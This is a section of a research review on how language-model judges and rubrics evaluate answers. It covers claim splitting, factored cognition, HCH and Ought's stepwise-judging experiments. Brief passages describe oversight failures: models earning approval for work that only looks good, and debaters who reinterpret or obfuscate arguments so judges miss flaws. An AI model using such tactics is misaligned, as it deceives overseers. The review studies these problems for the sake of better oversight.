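DeCE differs from a single overall score in several ways at once. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Xinran Zhang, 2026) makes a cleaner comparison. Each judge received a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A candidate that was correct but left out part of the reference answer counted as partially supported.

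Zhang tested four sets of instructions. In the first, the judge broke the candidate answer into claims and checked each against the reference. In the second, it broke the reference into claims and looked for each in the candidate. The third combined both checks, and the fourth used neither, with the judge applying a short rubric to the answer as a whole. Each design used a single call, so the judge always had both texts in view. The study therefore isolates the effect of breaking a text into claims from the effect of splitting the judgment across calls.

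The test used three sets of 200 questions. ASQA has ambiguous questions with several right answers, QAMPARI has questions whose answers are lists, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common misconceptions. Each question had two candidate answers. One copied the reference word for word. The other was a wrong answer for TruthfulQA, and half of the correct answers for ASQA and QAMPARI. A judge that called every candidate supported would score 50%.

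These are the accuracies on ASQA:

| Judge | Splits the candidate | Splits neither (rubric) | Splits the reference | Splits both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% | 80.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | not run | not run |

Compared with the rubric, splitting the candidate was 7.25 to 15.5 points less accurate, and splitting the reference was 12.5 to 21.3 points more accurate. Almost all of the difference came from the half-complete answers. GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of them as partial when it split the candidate and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more text than the rubric. Splitting both texts used over 70% more and was less accurate than splitting the reference alone, perhaps because a long list of confirmed claims makes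 an incomplete answer look better.

On QAMPARI, the rubric was again more accurate than splitting the candidate, by 1.75 to 7 points. On TruthfulQA, splitting the candidate matched or beat the rubric for all four judges, and was clearly more accurate with Gemini Flash Lite (96.3% against 93.0%) and Sonnet (97.5% against 94.5%). A misconception contradicts the reference, so checking the candidate's claims one by one directs the judge to the error.

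Surprisingly, a judge with the full reference can miss that half the answer is gone. One possible reason is that the rubric mentioned completeness and the instructions for splitting the candidate didn't. Zhang therefore wrote a version of those instructions that explicitly asked for completeness and tried it on 50 ASQA answers. Opus stayed at 78%, while three versions of the rubric reached 88% to 94%.

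The form the judge filled in may matter more. The rubric's form had an entry for "unsupported or missing points", whereas the form for splitting the candidate had entries only for the candidate's own claims. Zhang also ran the rubric with the second form and told the judge not to split anything. On the same 50 answers, Opus fell from 88% to 80% and GPT-4.1 from 72% to 62%, most of the way down to their scores with splitting (78% and 58%). The sample is small, but the result suggests that much of the drop with splitting comes from giving the judge nowhere to write down what is missing.

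All of these accuracies depend on a strict idea of completeness. Zhang labelled 60 of the answers by hand and disagreed with the constructed labels on nine, all of them half-complete ASQA answers that Zhang considered fully supported. One gave the date on which the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment but not the date on which Congress passed it, which the reference also covered. Against these looser labels the order of the designs reversed:

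| Judge | Splits the candidate | Splits neither (rubric) | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54 of 60 | 52 | 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54 | 53 | 51 |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55 | 53 | 52 |

The gaps are only a few answers wide and rest on one person's labels. But changing only the labels was enough to put splitting the candidate ahead of the rubric for every judge.

Splitting the reference can also be too strict in practice. When Zhang gave the judges answers that models had written in the ordinary way, the judges that split the reference accepted only 16–38% of the full answers. Not every rejection was a mistake, because some of those answers were incomplete by the standard of the reference. But this kind of check treats all gaps alike. If the reference on warfarin and ibuprofen also named a few brands of painkiller, the check would mark both a reply without the brand names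 and a reply without the bleeding warning as partially supported.

### Giving each claim the right evidence

Even where omissions don't matter, splitting may not give better verdicts on what an answer does say. Hu, Long and Wang (2024) noted in *Decomposition Dilemmas* that some studies had reported improvements and others declines. *MiniCheck* (2024) found almost no change in GPT-4's accuracy when it checked the parts of a claim separately, at two to four times the cost. According to Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Hu and colleagues' results show that weak verifiers gain more than strong ones, because smaller claims are easier to check. That would fit the result for GPT-4, a strong verifier.

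Akhter and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that splitting a claim helps only if the evidence is split to match. They took 399 complex rumours that people had posted on Twitter during breaking news and divided them into 1,169 sub-claims. Annotators labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. A language model, Qwen3-14B, then judged whether each whole rumour was true or false. Its F1, a measure of accuracy that here gives equal importance to true and false rumours, depended on what it received:

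| What the judge received along with the rumour | F1 |
|---|---|
| All the evidence, no sub-claims | .564 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, all the evidence repeated for each | .587 |
| Sub-claims with correct labels, each with its own evidence | .627 |
| Sub-claims without labels, all the evidence repeated for each | .581 |
| Sub-claims without labels, each with its own evidence | .549 |

Matching the evidence to the sub-claims raised F1 from .564 to .627. Repeating the same evidence gave no reliable gain, even though the judge had the correct label for every sub-claim. On a larger collection of fact-checks from many fields, which had no sub-claim labels, adding sub-claims and repeating the evidence lowered F1 from .755 to .688.

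The gain to .627 is an upper limit, because people supplied both the labels and the evidence. The annotators chose sentences that justified their labels, so the matched evidence already reflects some of their judgement. When given the same sentences without the labels, the judge did slightly worse than it did on the unsplit rumour. A short extract shows whether one part of a story is supported, but it may leave out facts that connect the parts.

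A working system has to predict the labels, and its predictions are often wrong. Akhter and colleagues tried predicting them with Qwen3-14B itself and with a graph neural network, a much smaller model that they trained on the links between tweets and news articles. With repeated evidence, F1 fell to .434 for Qwen's labels and .442 for the network's, well below the .564 for judging the rumour whole. With matched evidence, F1 was .596 and .584. One likely reason is that a judge can notice a wrong label when the relevant sentence is right beside it, but tends to rely on the label when it would have to search a long block of text again.

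The two predictors made different mistakes. When the network answered true or false on a sub-claim that had a definite answer, it was right about as often as Qwen (62.5% and 64.6%). But it answered "unverified" for 35% of all sub-claims, compared with 16% for Qwen. Its F1 on sub-claims, the usual measure, was much lower than Qwen's (.458 against .569), yet the final verdicts based on its labels were almost as good as those based on Qwen's when the evidence was matched.

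Akhter and colleagues conclude that abstaining does less damage than a wrong verdict. The final judge can still use the evidence to settle a claim labelled "unverified". But if a claim is wrongly labelled "false", the judge has a reason to reject a rumour that may be true, and must overrule the earlier finding to reach the right answer. If a checker of the medicines reply weren't sure whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it would do better to report its doubt than to guess.

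The evidence for this is suggestive but limited. The network's results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of .12, and the test set had only 240 sub-claims. Abstaining also meant that the network detected only 4% of the false sub-claims, while Qwen detected 31%. The final judge was a language model, which could treat "unverified" as an open question, but under a rule that every claim must be supported, "unverified" would fail the answer just as "false" does.

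### What a claim loses outside its answer

The model that lists an answer's claims also makes mistakes. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) points out that the model can add claims the answer never made and leave out claims it did make, including false ones. The model can also split the same text into more or fewer claims. Any of these can change the same answer's FActScore, so a developer who compares two models needs to use the same extraction method for both.

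A claim can also lose its meaning even when it is extracted accurately. A judge can't assess "It can irritate the stomach" without knowing what "it" refers to. Extraction can also remove the connections between facts. The reply says that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach, "so many people take it with food". An extractor that returns these as two separate facts drops the "so", and with it the claim that people take ibuprofen with food because it can irritate the stomach.

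Decontextualisation repairs the missing references, but the rewriter has to decide how much to add. *Molecular Facts* (2024) found that between 1.7% and 9.6% of rewritten claims contained more than they needed. If such a claim fails, it is hard to tell whether the original statement or the added detail was wrong. A biography contains dozens of claims, so a single answer can easily have several of these. Rewriting can also hide real ambiguity. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) criticises earlier methods for ignoring ambiguity or assuming that context always resolves it, and warns that a rewriter which fills the gap from its own knowledge may introduce an error.

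Two newer systems give the extractor more context. VETSCORE provides everything in the answer since the last heading. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues, 2026) provides the original question and two sentences on either side, and lets the extractor flag a sentence that can't be made to stand alone. Its extractor also identifies causal, temporal and other relations before splitting a sentence, which should preserve the "so" in the medicines reply.

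Even a good rewrite clarifies only what the words refer to. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026), a review of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that decontextualisation doesn't specify the quantity, period or population a claim is about. For example, "Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach" stands alone, but it leaves out that the patient takes warfarin. A rewriter could put that back in ("Ibuprofen can irritate the stomach of someone who takes warfarin"), which might prompt the judge to think of bleeding. But this would add something the original sentence didn't say, which *Molecular Facts* warns against.

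Another repair leaves the split unchanged and checks the full claim at the end. *The Warrant Gap* (Dey and Collomosse, 2026) tested this with a rigid split, in which a model looks for evidence on the who, what, when, where, why and how of a claim and scores each separately. Suppose the claim is that a mayor resigned in March after a flood. One article reports that the mayor resigned in May, and another reports a flood in March. Each part of the claim has some support, but neither article supports the whole. In the repair, the model rechecks the evidence for any passage that supports or contradicts the full claim and revises its verdict to match.

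The results on FEVER, a set of short claims that people wrote from Wikipedia, show how much the way of splitting matters:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Gemma2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge the claim whole | 88.2% | 88.7% |
| Score who, what, when and so on separately | 64.6% | 61.1% |
| Score them separately, then re-score against the full claim | 84.5% | 78.7% |
| Split into atomic claims | 87.2% | 93.3% |

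Across three models and four datasets, rigid splitting lowered accuracy in 10 of 12 cases, and re-scoring recovered 53.2% of the loss. Atomic claims did much better on FEVER, but most FEVER claims contain little more than one fact, so there was little to split. On a dataset whose claims contain about three facts each, atomic splitting lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 71.8% to 66.5% and raised Gemma2-9B's from 74.8% to 76.5%.

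Re-scoring did have one advantage over judging the claim whole. A separate model checked the FEVER claims that Gemma2-9B called supported, and found that the text Gemma cited established the claim in 59.3% of cases after re-scoring and 49.7% when Gemma judged the claim whole. People who need to inspect the evidence may accept some loss of accuracy to get better citations. Dey and Collomosse say re-scoring doesn't solve the problem of omitted context, where a passage supports the claim but something outside it would overturn the verdict.

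The remaining repair is to change the size of the claims. The smallest possible claim is not always the easiest to judge. Lu and colleagues defined a claim's size as the base-2 logarithm of the number of facts in it, so a claim with one fact has size 0, two facts size 1, and four facts size 2. They measured the confidence of different verifiers at each size as the gap between the probabilities of "true" and "false". With retrieved evidence, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was most confident about single facts, an older Llama model about pairs, and a T5 model trained for fact-checking about groups of four.

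Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two, rewarding it when the verifier became more confident. This raised accuracy by about 12 points on average for Perplexity claims containing two or four facts. On claims from ChatGPT, the extra confidence was often misplaced. When four-fact ChatGPT claims were checked against retrieved passages, the trained network's splits produced higher confidence than FActScore's (.644 versus .616) but lower accuracy (65.2% versus 84.4%).

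Magomere and colleagues reward their extractor for correct final verdicts, rather than confident ones, and for claims that meet a quality checklist. It produced about 8 claims per text, compared with 23 for FActScore's instructions and fewer than 2 for the network trained by Lu and colleagues. Its average F1 over six tests was 71.8%, against 65.5% for the same model with FActScore's instructions. More than half of that gain came from new instructions, since the model reached about 69.2% with them before any training.

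## Factored cognition: judges who see one step of an argument

Checking an answer claim by claim treats it as a list of statements, each true or false by itself. An argument also depends on how its statements connect. If a report concludes from several trials that a drug is safe, someone has to check both what each trial found and whether those findings justify the conclusion. Under factored cognition, many workers would split both kinds of checking, each seeing only a small piece.

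*Factored Cognition* (2018), a talk by Andreas Stuhlmüller of the non-profit Ought, describes how factored cognition could work. Each worker receives a question in an isolated workspace and has about 15 minutes to answer it, take notes, or send sub-questions to other workers, who have the same options. Information moves between workspaces only through questions and answers. Stuhlmüller later added that factored cognition is the research question of whether complex thinking can be divided like this, not a safety method in its own right.

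### Overseeing systems that know more than their overseers

Developers often train models by rewarding results that people approve of. This gets riskier as the work becomes too hard for those people to check, because a model can then earn approval for work that only looks good. Stuhlmüller proposes that people approve the individual steps of the reasoning instead. A bad result would then require a series of steps that people had endorsed. He calls this far from a guarantee, but a better place to start.

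This is useful only if the small steps add up to more than a person could do alone. In a thought experiment on the project page for Ought's *Factored Cognition*, you have 15 minutes to answer a hard question, but you can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, whose answers arrive instantly. Each copy might have 100 assistants too, and so on.

Paul Christiano, who developed much of the theory behind this, took the idea to its limit and called it HCH, which stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Let H(q, M) be the answer a person gives to question q when they can consult a machine M. HCH is then the machine that satisfies

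HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

The person consults a machine that answers exactly as the person would if they had the machine. This amounts to an endless tree of copies of the person, each doing a little thinking. Nobody can build that, so Christiano proposed approximating it. A person works with a few copies of a model, developers train a new model to give the answers this team gives, and copies of the new model replace the old ones in the next round.

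The trained model copies the team's answers but not the individual steps the team took. Stuhlmüller acknowledges this in his later notes and says developers would still need a way to verify that the model behaves as the team did.

### A small question tree

Suppose a worker has to decide whether the medicines reply is safe for the patient to follow. The worker could ask three sub-questions, each of which goes to someone new:

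1. "Which medicines does this patient take or want to take?" The second worker reads the patient's message and answers, "Warfarin and ibuprofen."
2. "What serious harm can warfarin and ibuprofen do together?" The third worker sees only this question and answers, "Serious bleeding."
3. "Does this reply warn about serious bleeding?" The fourth worker reads the reply and answers, "No."

The first worker combines the answers and rejects the reply. The third worker supplied the crucial fact without knowing that there was a patient or a reply. If the reply were a whole book, the first worker could pass a pointer to it, and the other workers could open only the parts they needed.

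The tree works because the first worker thought to ask about the two drugs together. If that worker had asked only whether each sentence was true, the answers would all have been yes. Stuhlmüller expected much of the work in good trees to go into deciding what to ask. A worker might first ask, "How should we check advice about medicines?" and then ask someone else to apply the answer. But someone still has to recognise a good approach, so this only moves the difficulty up a level.

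### Ought's experiment with film reviews

Ought tested the judging half of the idea with people and published the results in January 2020 as *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*. Ought's staff played the experts. One expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built an argument for the claim, whether or not it was true. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotes that undermined the argument.

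Each argument came in three versions, and no judge saw the review. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they saw the claim with quotes for and against it. At depth 2, the claim rested on subclaims, each with its own quotes, and the steps went to different judges. Some saw the claim and its subclaims, and estimated how likely the claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotes and estimated how likely that subclaim was.

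Ought built 51 of these trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them fully, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. The depth-2 versions had 207 steps in total. Ought reports 2,722 judgments across the three depths, with at least four people judging each step, but doesn't say how many people took part overall. An argument passed only if every step passed.

| Version | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
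|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 0: the claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| Depth 1: claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Depth 2: claim, subclaims and quotes | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

The depth-0 version checks whether people could simply guess, and they couldn't. Their median estimate was 50% for true and false claims alike, and when they had to choose, they were right on 20 of the 51. The 55% in the table is barely better than the 51% they would score by rejecting everything. So the judges at depths 1 and 2 got their extra accuracy from the arguments.

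The success was still modest, because even at depth 2 the procedure rejected more than half of the true claims. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, so the results depended on how Ought combined their estimates. Ought chose the settings for each depth after seeing the data. The best setting for depth 2 passed a step only if all or nearly all of its judges gave it more than a 23% chance. Under another setting, which required the median judge to give at least 75%, accuracy was 55%.

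The experiment is weaker evidence about splitting than its design suggests. A depth-1 argument has only one step, so its judges saw all of it. Only the depth-2 version divided an argument among judges, and Ought says the results don't show whether depth 2 differs from depth 1. Some depth-2 judges also had up to 400 characters of subclaims to read, while depth-1 judges had 200 characters of quotes. A clearer test would have given the whole depth-2 argument to one judge.

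Ought studied the mistakes made under a third setting, in which nine false claims were accepted and 12 true ones rejected. In eight of the nine false acceptances, judges missed that part of the claim had no evidence. One such claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited about its spread. Neither showed that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and in fact the reviewer admired the film's artistic take on history. The human judges, who saw only one step, missed omissions much as the language-model judges did with half-complete answers.

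The true claims failed for different reasons. In six of the 12 cases, the evidence was indirect or ambiguous. A critic can spend two paragraphs making a film sound good without ever saying so directly, and a few short quotes won't convey that impression. Mistakes by the experts who wrote the claims and arguments contributed to eight of the 12 failures.

Ought lists other limitations. The same expert wrote each claim and its argument, and was told to choose claims that suited a depth-2 tree. The staff knew what the experiment was for. The claims were also close to the text, so the results may not apply to longer chains of inference. Some participants judged several steps of one tree, although Ought excluded judgments from people who said this had influenced them. The instructions changed slightly during the experiment, and the number of judgments per step varied.

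### Whether a false conclusion must have a step that looks false

The hope behind stepwise judging depends on being able to trace a false conclusion to a particular error. If an argument's premises guarantee its conclusion and the conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false. If that premise rests on premises of its own, the same reasoning applies to them. Following the false premises back must eventually lead to a step that doesn't follow or to evidence that doesn't support what it is cited for.

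So every argument for a false conclusion has a bad step somewhere. But this doesn't mean the step will look bad to someone who sees nothing else. Consider this invented argument that ibuprofen is safe for the patient on warfarin:

| What the judge sees | What the judge must decide |
|---|---|
| The patient plans to take one tablet three times a day. The packet says one or two tablets, up to three times a day. | Will the patient take ibuprofen as directed? |
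| The leaflet says, "Ibuprofen is safe if you follow the directions in this leaflet." | Does the leaflet say ibuprofen is safe for people who take it as directed? |
| The patient will take ibuprofen as directed. Ibuprofen is safe for people who take it as directed. | If both statements are true, is ibuprofen safe for this patient? |

A careful judge could answer yes to each question even though the conclusion is false. In the first step, "as directed" means "at the right dose". In the second, it means following every direction in the leaflet, including the instruction not to take ibuprofen with warfarin, which the quote leaves out.

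If the phrase had one meaning throughout, some step would fail. If it means the right dose, the leaflet doesn't support the second step. If it means all the directions, the first step is false because the patient is about to break one. But each judge picks the meaning that suits the text they see, and the third judge sees two identical phrases that seem to fit together.

Spelling the phrase out resolves the ambiguity. If the first statement becomes "The patient will take ibuprofen at the dose on the packet", the third judge can see that it doesn't match "people who follow all the directions in the leaflet". The fix is easy once someone has noticed the problem, but a person who reads only one step has little reason to notice it.

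In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe meeting this problem at OpenAI in 2019. They had experts argue about physics puzzles in front of judges who didn't know the answer, with one expert defending a wrong answer. When the opponent challenged part of the wrong argument, its defender could reinterpret that part in whatever way was convenient. The defender also often divided the problem in a misleading way and then made claims that were individually true, so checking each claim wouldn't reveal the fault in the division. A long argument can also contain a flaw that even the opposing expert can't locate. Researchers call such an argument obfuscated.

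Missing context causes trouble even when the words keep their meaning. In Ought's experiment, one false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. The supporting quotes called them "rich kids" and "slumming brats". Those words make the claim plausible, but the rest of the review indicates that they are immature adults, one of them a college graduate. Ought describes such cases with two probabilities. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the whole review, then

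P(S | q) > 0.6 but P(S | q, t) < 0.1

A judge who sees only q and answers "probably" has made no mistake. The contrary evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the opposing expert had no short quote to counter the first one.

Many ordinary arguments also have steps that are only likely to be true. If five independent steps each have an 85% chance of being true, all five are true only 44% of the time (0.85^5). A rule that accepts an argument when every step clears a threshold below 85% would still accept this one, even if every judge assessed its step correctly.

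### The comparison with human organisations

Sceptics have called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and doubt that it would do better than finite ones. They think large organisations struggle even though most office workers are honest and trying to help, because explaining a task takes time and tasks never divide cleanly. For example, a software fault may be easiest to fix by changing the hardware, but only someone who understands both will see that. Likewise, a business owner and a lawyer who draft a contract together will probably do worse than one person who knows both the business and the law.

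Defenders reply that copies of one model, unlike office workers, have no careers to protect. They also argue that a good procedure for dividing work has to be developed only once, because every copy can then use it, and that a tree of copies that doubles at each level can grow far larger than any human organisation.

The sceptics answer that good intentions don't stop bad information from spreading. If workers pass on whatever seems most important or convincing, the messages that reach the top of a huge tree may be the most persuasive, whether or not they are true. The sceptics also see no sign that bureaucracies improve with size. They accept that some work divides well, as on an assembly line, but argue that overseeing advanced AI would require nearly every important problem to do so.

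Much of the dispute is about an experiment that Ought ran in late 2018. It asked people to solve problems, whereas *Evaluating Arguments* gave people finished arguments to judge. *Solving math problems by relay* describes how 103 volunteer programmers worked on mathematical puzzles that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each had ten minutes before handing the notes and code to the next person. They began 40 problems, spent 48 hours in total and solved four. On one problem, a wrong line of code remained until the last person in a chain of 41.

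One participant recalled that reading what others had written sometimes took the full ten minutes. Progress was easiest when someone had left a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. Finding a bug was harder because it often required understanding both the problem and the code.

Sceptics think the result was predictable, but the write-up is more cautious, since the players were inexperienced, many problems received little work, and Ought made no rigorous comparison with people working alone. The relay also limited time more than information, because players could see everything their predecessors had left. Catching up took much of the players' time, but it is less of a problem for a language model, which can read ten pages in seconds.

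The wrong line of code is more relevant to judging. Whether the line was right depended on what the rest of the program had to do, so a judge who saw only that line would have had little chance of catching the mistake. But judges have one advantage over problem-solvers, because they can divide a finished argument into the steps its author used, whereas the relay players had to invent the parts as they went. The objection about organisations is therefore weaker against stepwise judging than against stepwise problem-solving, except where the author's division is misleading.

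### Revising a split that fails

Another defence is that a bad decomposition can be repaired. In *Iterated Decomposition*, Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues at Ought (2023) did this with language models that answered questions about scientific papers. They started with a simple split, compared its results with known answers, traced each mistake to the call that caused it, and changed that call.

One task was to say whether a medical trial had used a placebo, a dummy treatment for comparison. In the first version, one model chose the most relevant paragraph and another answered from it, and the answer was right for 71% of 48 trials. In all 14 mistakes, the trial had used a placebo, but the first model had not chosen the paragraph that stated this most clearly. Reppert and colleagues added calls that checked every paragraph and others that examined each group of patients, and accuracy rose to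 98%.

Records of the individual calls showed that almost all of this gain came from the paragraph checks rather than the calls about patient groups. Without those records, a developer might have credited the more elaborate part of the split. A simple search for words such as "placebo" and "open-label" also reached 94%, so the 98% is weak evidence that the task needed many model calls. But the search described the placebo correctly in only 10% of 20 cases, compared with 65% for the revised split and 25% for the original.

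Other repairs had mixed results. Some paragraphs were unclear out of context, so Reppert and colleagues tried adding the missing background, as fact-checkers do with isolated claims. This raised accuracy from 55% to 65% for identifying a paper's experiments, but lowered it from 78% to 75% for naming the groups of patients and from 61% to 54% for describing how well patients kept to their treatment. Showing the model worked examples helped more, and raised accuracy on the treatment question to 70%.

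These repairs depended on having the correct answers, which showed the developers where the split had failed. Someone overseeing a system that knows more than any person would often not have those answers. Revision can still help if a split corrected on checkable problems also works on uncheckable ones. There is a little evidence for this. The method that worked best on the medical papers also worked best on questions about language-processing papers, where it raised accuracy from 38% to 69%. But those questions also had known answers and were no harder to check.

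### Language models as judges of single steps

In *Factored Verification*, George and Stuhlmüller (2023) checked summaries claim by claim for anything the source document didn't support. With ChatGPT as the judge, checking the claims in separate prompts gave 71.2% accuracy on 4,000 summaries. Listing and checking all the claims in one prompt gave 63.3%.

This is a fairly direct test of separate calls, and they raised the score by eight points. With GPT-4, the whole method scored 76.2%, while a single prompt that let the model reason before answering scored 75.5%. That gap is too small to mean much. George and Stuhlmüller don't report a one-prompt version of the claim check for GPT-4, so it's unclear how much separate calls helped the stronger model. Still, the pattern fits Rao and Callison-Burch's later finding that current judges gain little from separate calls.

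A summary's claims are mostly independent, whereas the steps of a mathematical solution build on each other. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta et al., 2025) tests whether a judge evaluates a step better when the only earlier steps it sees are that step's premises, the smallest set of earlier steps from which the step can be verified.

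The method varies how much of the solution each call sees. One call reads the solution so far and picks out the premises of the next step. Another sees only that step and checks its arithmetic, and a third checks whether the step follows from its premises. A program then traces the links between steps and marks any sound step that depends on a faulty one.

That last stage catches what Mukherjee and colleagues call accumulation errors. If a solution gives 12 × 4 as 46 and then adds 10 to get 56, the addition is correct but the result is wrong. A judge who sees only the addition should pass it, and the program can then mark the result as unreliable because it depends on the incorrect multiplication. Judging each step separately can expose these errors as long as the system also records which steps depend on which.

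The method identified errors 6 to 16 percentage points more accurately than a judge that read the whole solution up to each step and classified the step in one go. Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the gain to removing irrelevant text. But the method also used separate questions for arithmetic and logic, and a program to identify accumulation errors, so showing the judge less text may not account for all of the gain.

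Splitting the task of finding premises made the results worse. Mukherjee and colleagues compared asking for all of a step's premises at once with asking about each earlier step separately. For GPT-4o-mini, the separate questions lowered F1 by about 1, 10 and 24 points on three kinds of solution. Whether an earlier step is needed depends on what the other steps already provide, so it's hard to judge one step alone.

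Schoolbook mathematics also suits the method unusually well, because each step tends to have a few clear premises. *Graph of Verification* (2025) warns that extracting minimal premises is often unreliable in loosely structured prose, so it checks such text in larger blocks. *NCV* (2025) instead splits a long chain of reasoning into simple yes/no checks, arguing that a judge reading the whole chain spreads its attention too thinly. The film-review arguments show what can be lost when less orderly text is split into small pieces.

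Some methods of step-by-step checking let the judge see earlier steps. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) develops a theory of how to train step-by-step checkers, and assumes that a judge can assess each step given the problem and all the steps before it. That judge could catch the shift in "as directed" at the third step, because the judge would see both the dose and the leaflet quote. It would still miss the danger if no earlier step mentioned warfarin.

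The strictest local checks come from proof assistants such as Lean, programs that verify every step of a formal proof. A language model can translate its reasoning into Lean, which will reject any step that doesn't follow. Since each term needs a precise definition, "as directed" couldn't change its meaning halfway through. But *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that in the most rigorous system it surveyed, the language model still writes the statements to be proved and decides which cases they cover. If the model defines "safe" as "within the recommended dose", Lean will accept a valid proof that the patient can take ibuprofen, even if the drug is unsafe for them for another reason.

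## Who chooses the sub-questions, and how they set the standard

Rubrics have the same weakness as the Lean proof, because whoever writes the questions can decide much of the result in advance. For example, the reply about medicines passed every check until someone added one about bleeding.

### Checks for content nobody requested

Asgari and colleagues measured how much of a grader's strictness comes from the list of questions and how much from the judge. In their cloud-security task, an automated agent inspects a company's cloud account and reports its weaknesses. They invented 12 accounts and planted two weaknesses in each, so they knew what a correct report had to contain. For each account they prepared two correct reports and four with one flaw each, such as a missing weakness, an invented one or an exaggerated threat.

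In one account, payroll files are open to the public and logging is off, so there is no record of who reads them. A report that states both facts is correct.

One set had six hand-written checks for each account. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote another set of 12 after reading the inventory, a list of the account's settings. A report passed only if it passed every check in the set. With the hand-written checks, 96% to 98% of correct reports passed, compared with 2% to 8% with the model-written checks. Both sets rejected every flawed report. Keeping only the four checks that Opus ranked as most important raised that set's pass rate to just 21%.

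Changing the judge made little difference to the results of either set of checks. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 passed 96% to 100% of correct reports with the hand-written checks and 0% to 4% with the model-written ones. They differed only when they rated reports from 1 to 5 on general qualities such as completeness. If a pass required full marks, Haiku passed 12.5% of correct reports and Opus passed 79.2%. When a question is vague, each judge has to set its own standard for a 5. All three judges are Claude models, so models from other companies might differ more.

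The model-written checks failed correct reports because they required things the task didn't. One check required the report to recommend closing public access to the payroll files. That is sensible advice, but the agent's job was only to report weaknesses. Another check required the report to cover minor settings, which the task made optional.

This doesn't show that people write better rubrics than models, because whoever wrote the checks by hand knew which weaknesses were planted, while Opus had only the inventory and a general description of the task. A security expert given only what Opus had might also have expected recommendations. Opus got the missing information when it saw 36 reports marked pass or fail. After it used them to revise an earlier draft of its own, the share of correct reports that passed rose from 6% to between 81% and 83%.

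### How accuracy hides a rubric that fails everything

A developer who tested that earlier draft in the usual way might have thought it was good. People often build test sets by planting defects in good work, and one good report can yield many bad ones, so most of the set is flawed. If p is the flawed share, then

accuracy = (1 − p) × share of correct work passed + p × share of flawed work caught

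The table applies this to two rubrics on a larger set of 108 reports, and to a grader that fails everything.

| Grader | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught | Accuracy if half the set is flawed | Accuracy if 90% is flawed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 97.2% | 83.3% | 90% | 85% |
| Opus's draft | 5.6% | 98.6% | 52% | 89% |
| Fails everything | 0% | 100% | 50% | 90% |

On the mostly flawed set, the useless grader ranks first and the best rubric ranks last. Asgari and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both rates, or their average, balanced accuracy.

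The hand-written checks catch fewer flaws here because the larger set includes 12 reports that omit another real weakness, and the checks missed all 12. Nobody had told the rubric's author about that weakness.

### Asking a model to improve the rubric

Asking a model to review a rubric for gaps and ambiguous wording can make the rubric reject more correct reports. Asgari and colleagues had models revise rubrics for four rounds without giving them any labels. Starting from the hand-written checks, Opus produced rubrics that passed 6% of correct reports in one run and 11% in another. Haiku's revisions also lowered the figure to 6%, and Sonnet's lowered it to 64%. Much of the new strictness came from requiring recommendations again. Opus's final rubrics contained 13 such requirements across the 12 accounts, up from one.

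Self-review could also make a rubric too lenient. The rubric that Opus had revised using labels included an open question about whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the inventory. That question caught all 12 reports with the unexpected omission. On review, Opus deleted it from nearly every account as too vague, and the catch rate fell to 25% in one run and 8% in the other. Sonnet kept the question but turned it into a list of the weaknesses it expected, which can't catch the omission of a weakness that isn't listed.

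Testing the rubric on model-written examples didn't reveal the problem, because the reports the model labeled good included recommendations. The model wrote 72 test reports along with the verdicts they should receive, and the judge's verdicts matched on at least 71. The rubric still failed 94% of the real correct reports.

The same thing happened on a set of answers that human annotators had marked as faithful or unfaithful to their sources. Revising the checks with 48 labelled examples raised the pass rate for faithful answers from 43% to 71%, but one round of self-review then lowered it to 46%. Allowing the reviser only to delete or merge checks largely prevented the drift.

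### Dividing the credit and the blame

To find out which checks were responsible, Asgari and colleagues used the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players who produced it. Here the players are the checks, which are added to an empty rubric one by one. A check's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which adding it turns a pass into a fail.

When every check must pass and an output fails the checks in a set F, the first check in F to arrive changes the verdict. Each check in F is equally likely to come first, so each gets 1/|F|, and all the others get zero.

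Suppose a rubric for the medicines question has three checks. Check A is whether the reply warns about bleeding, B is whether it tells the patient to ask a doctor or pharmacist first, and C is whether it suggests another painkiller. Doctors have labelled three replies:

| Reply | Doctors' label | Checks failed | Share of the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
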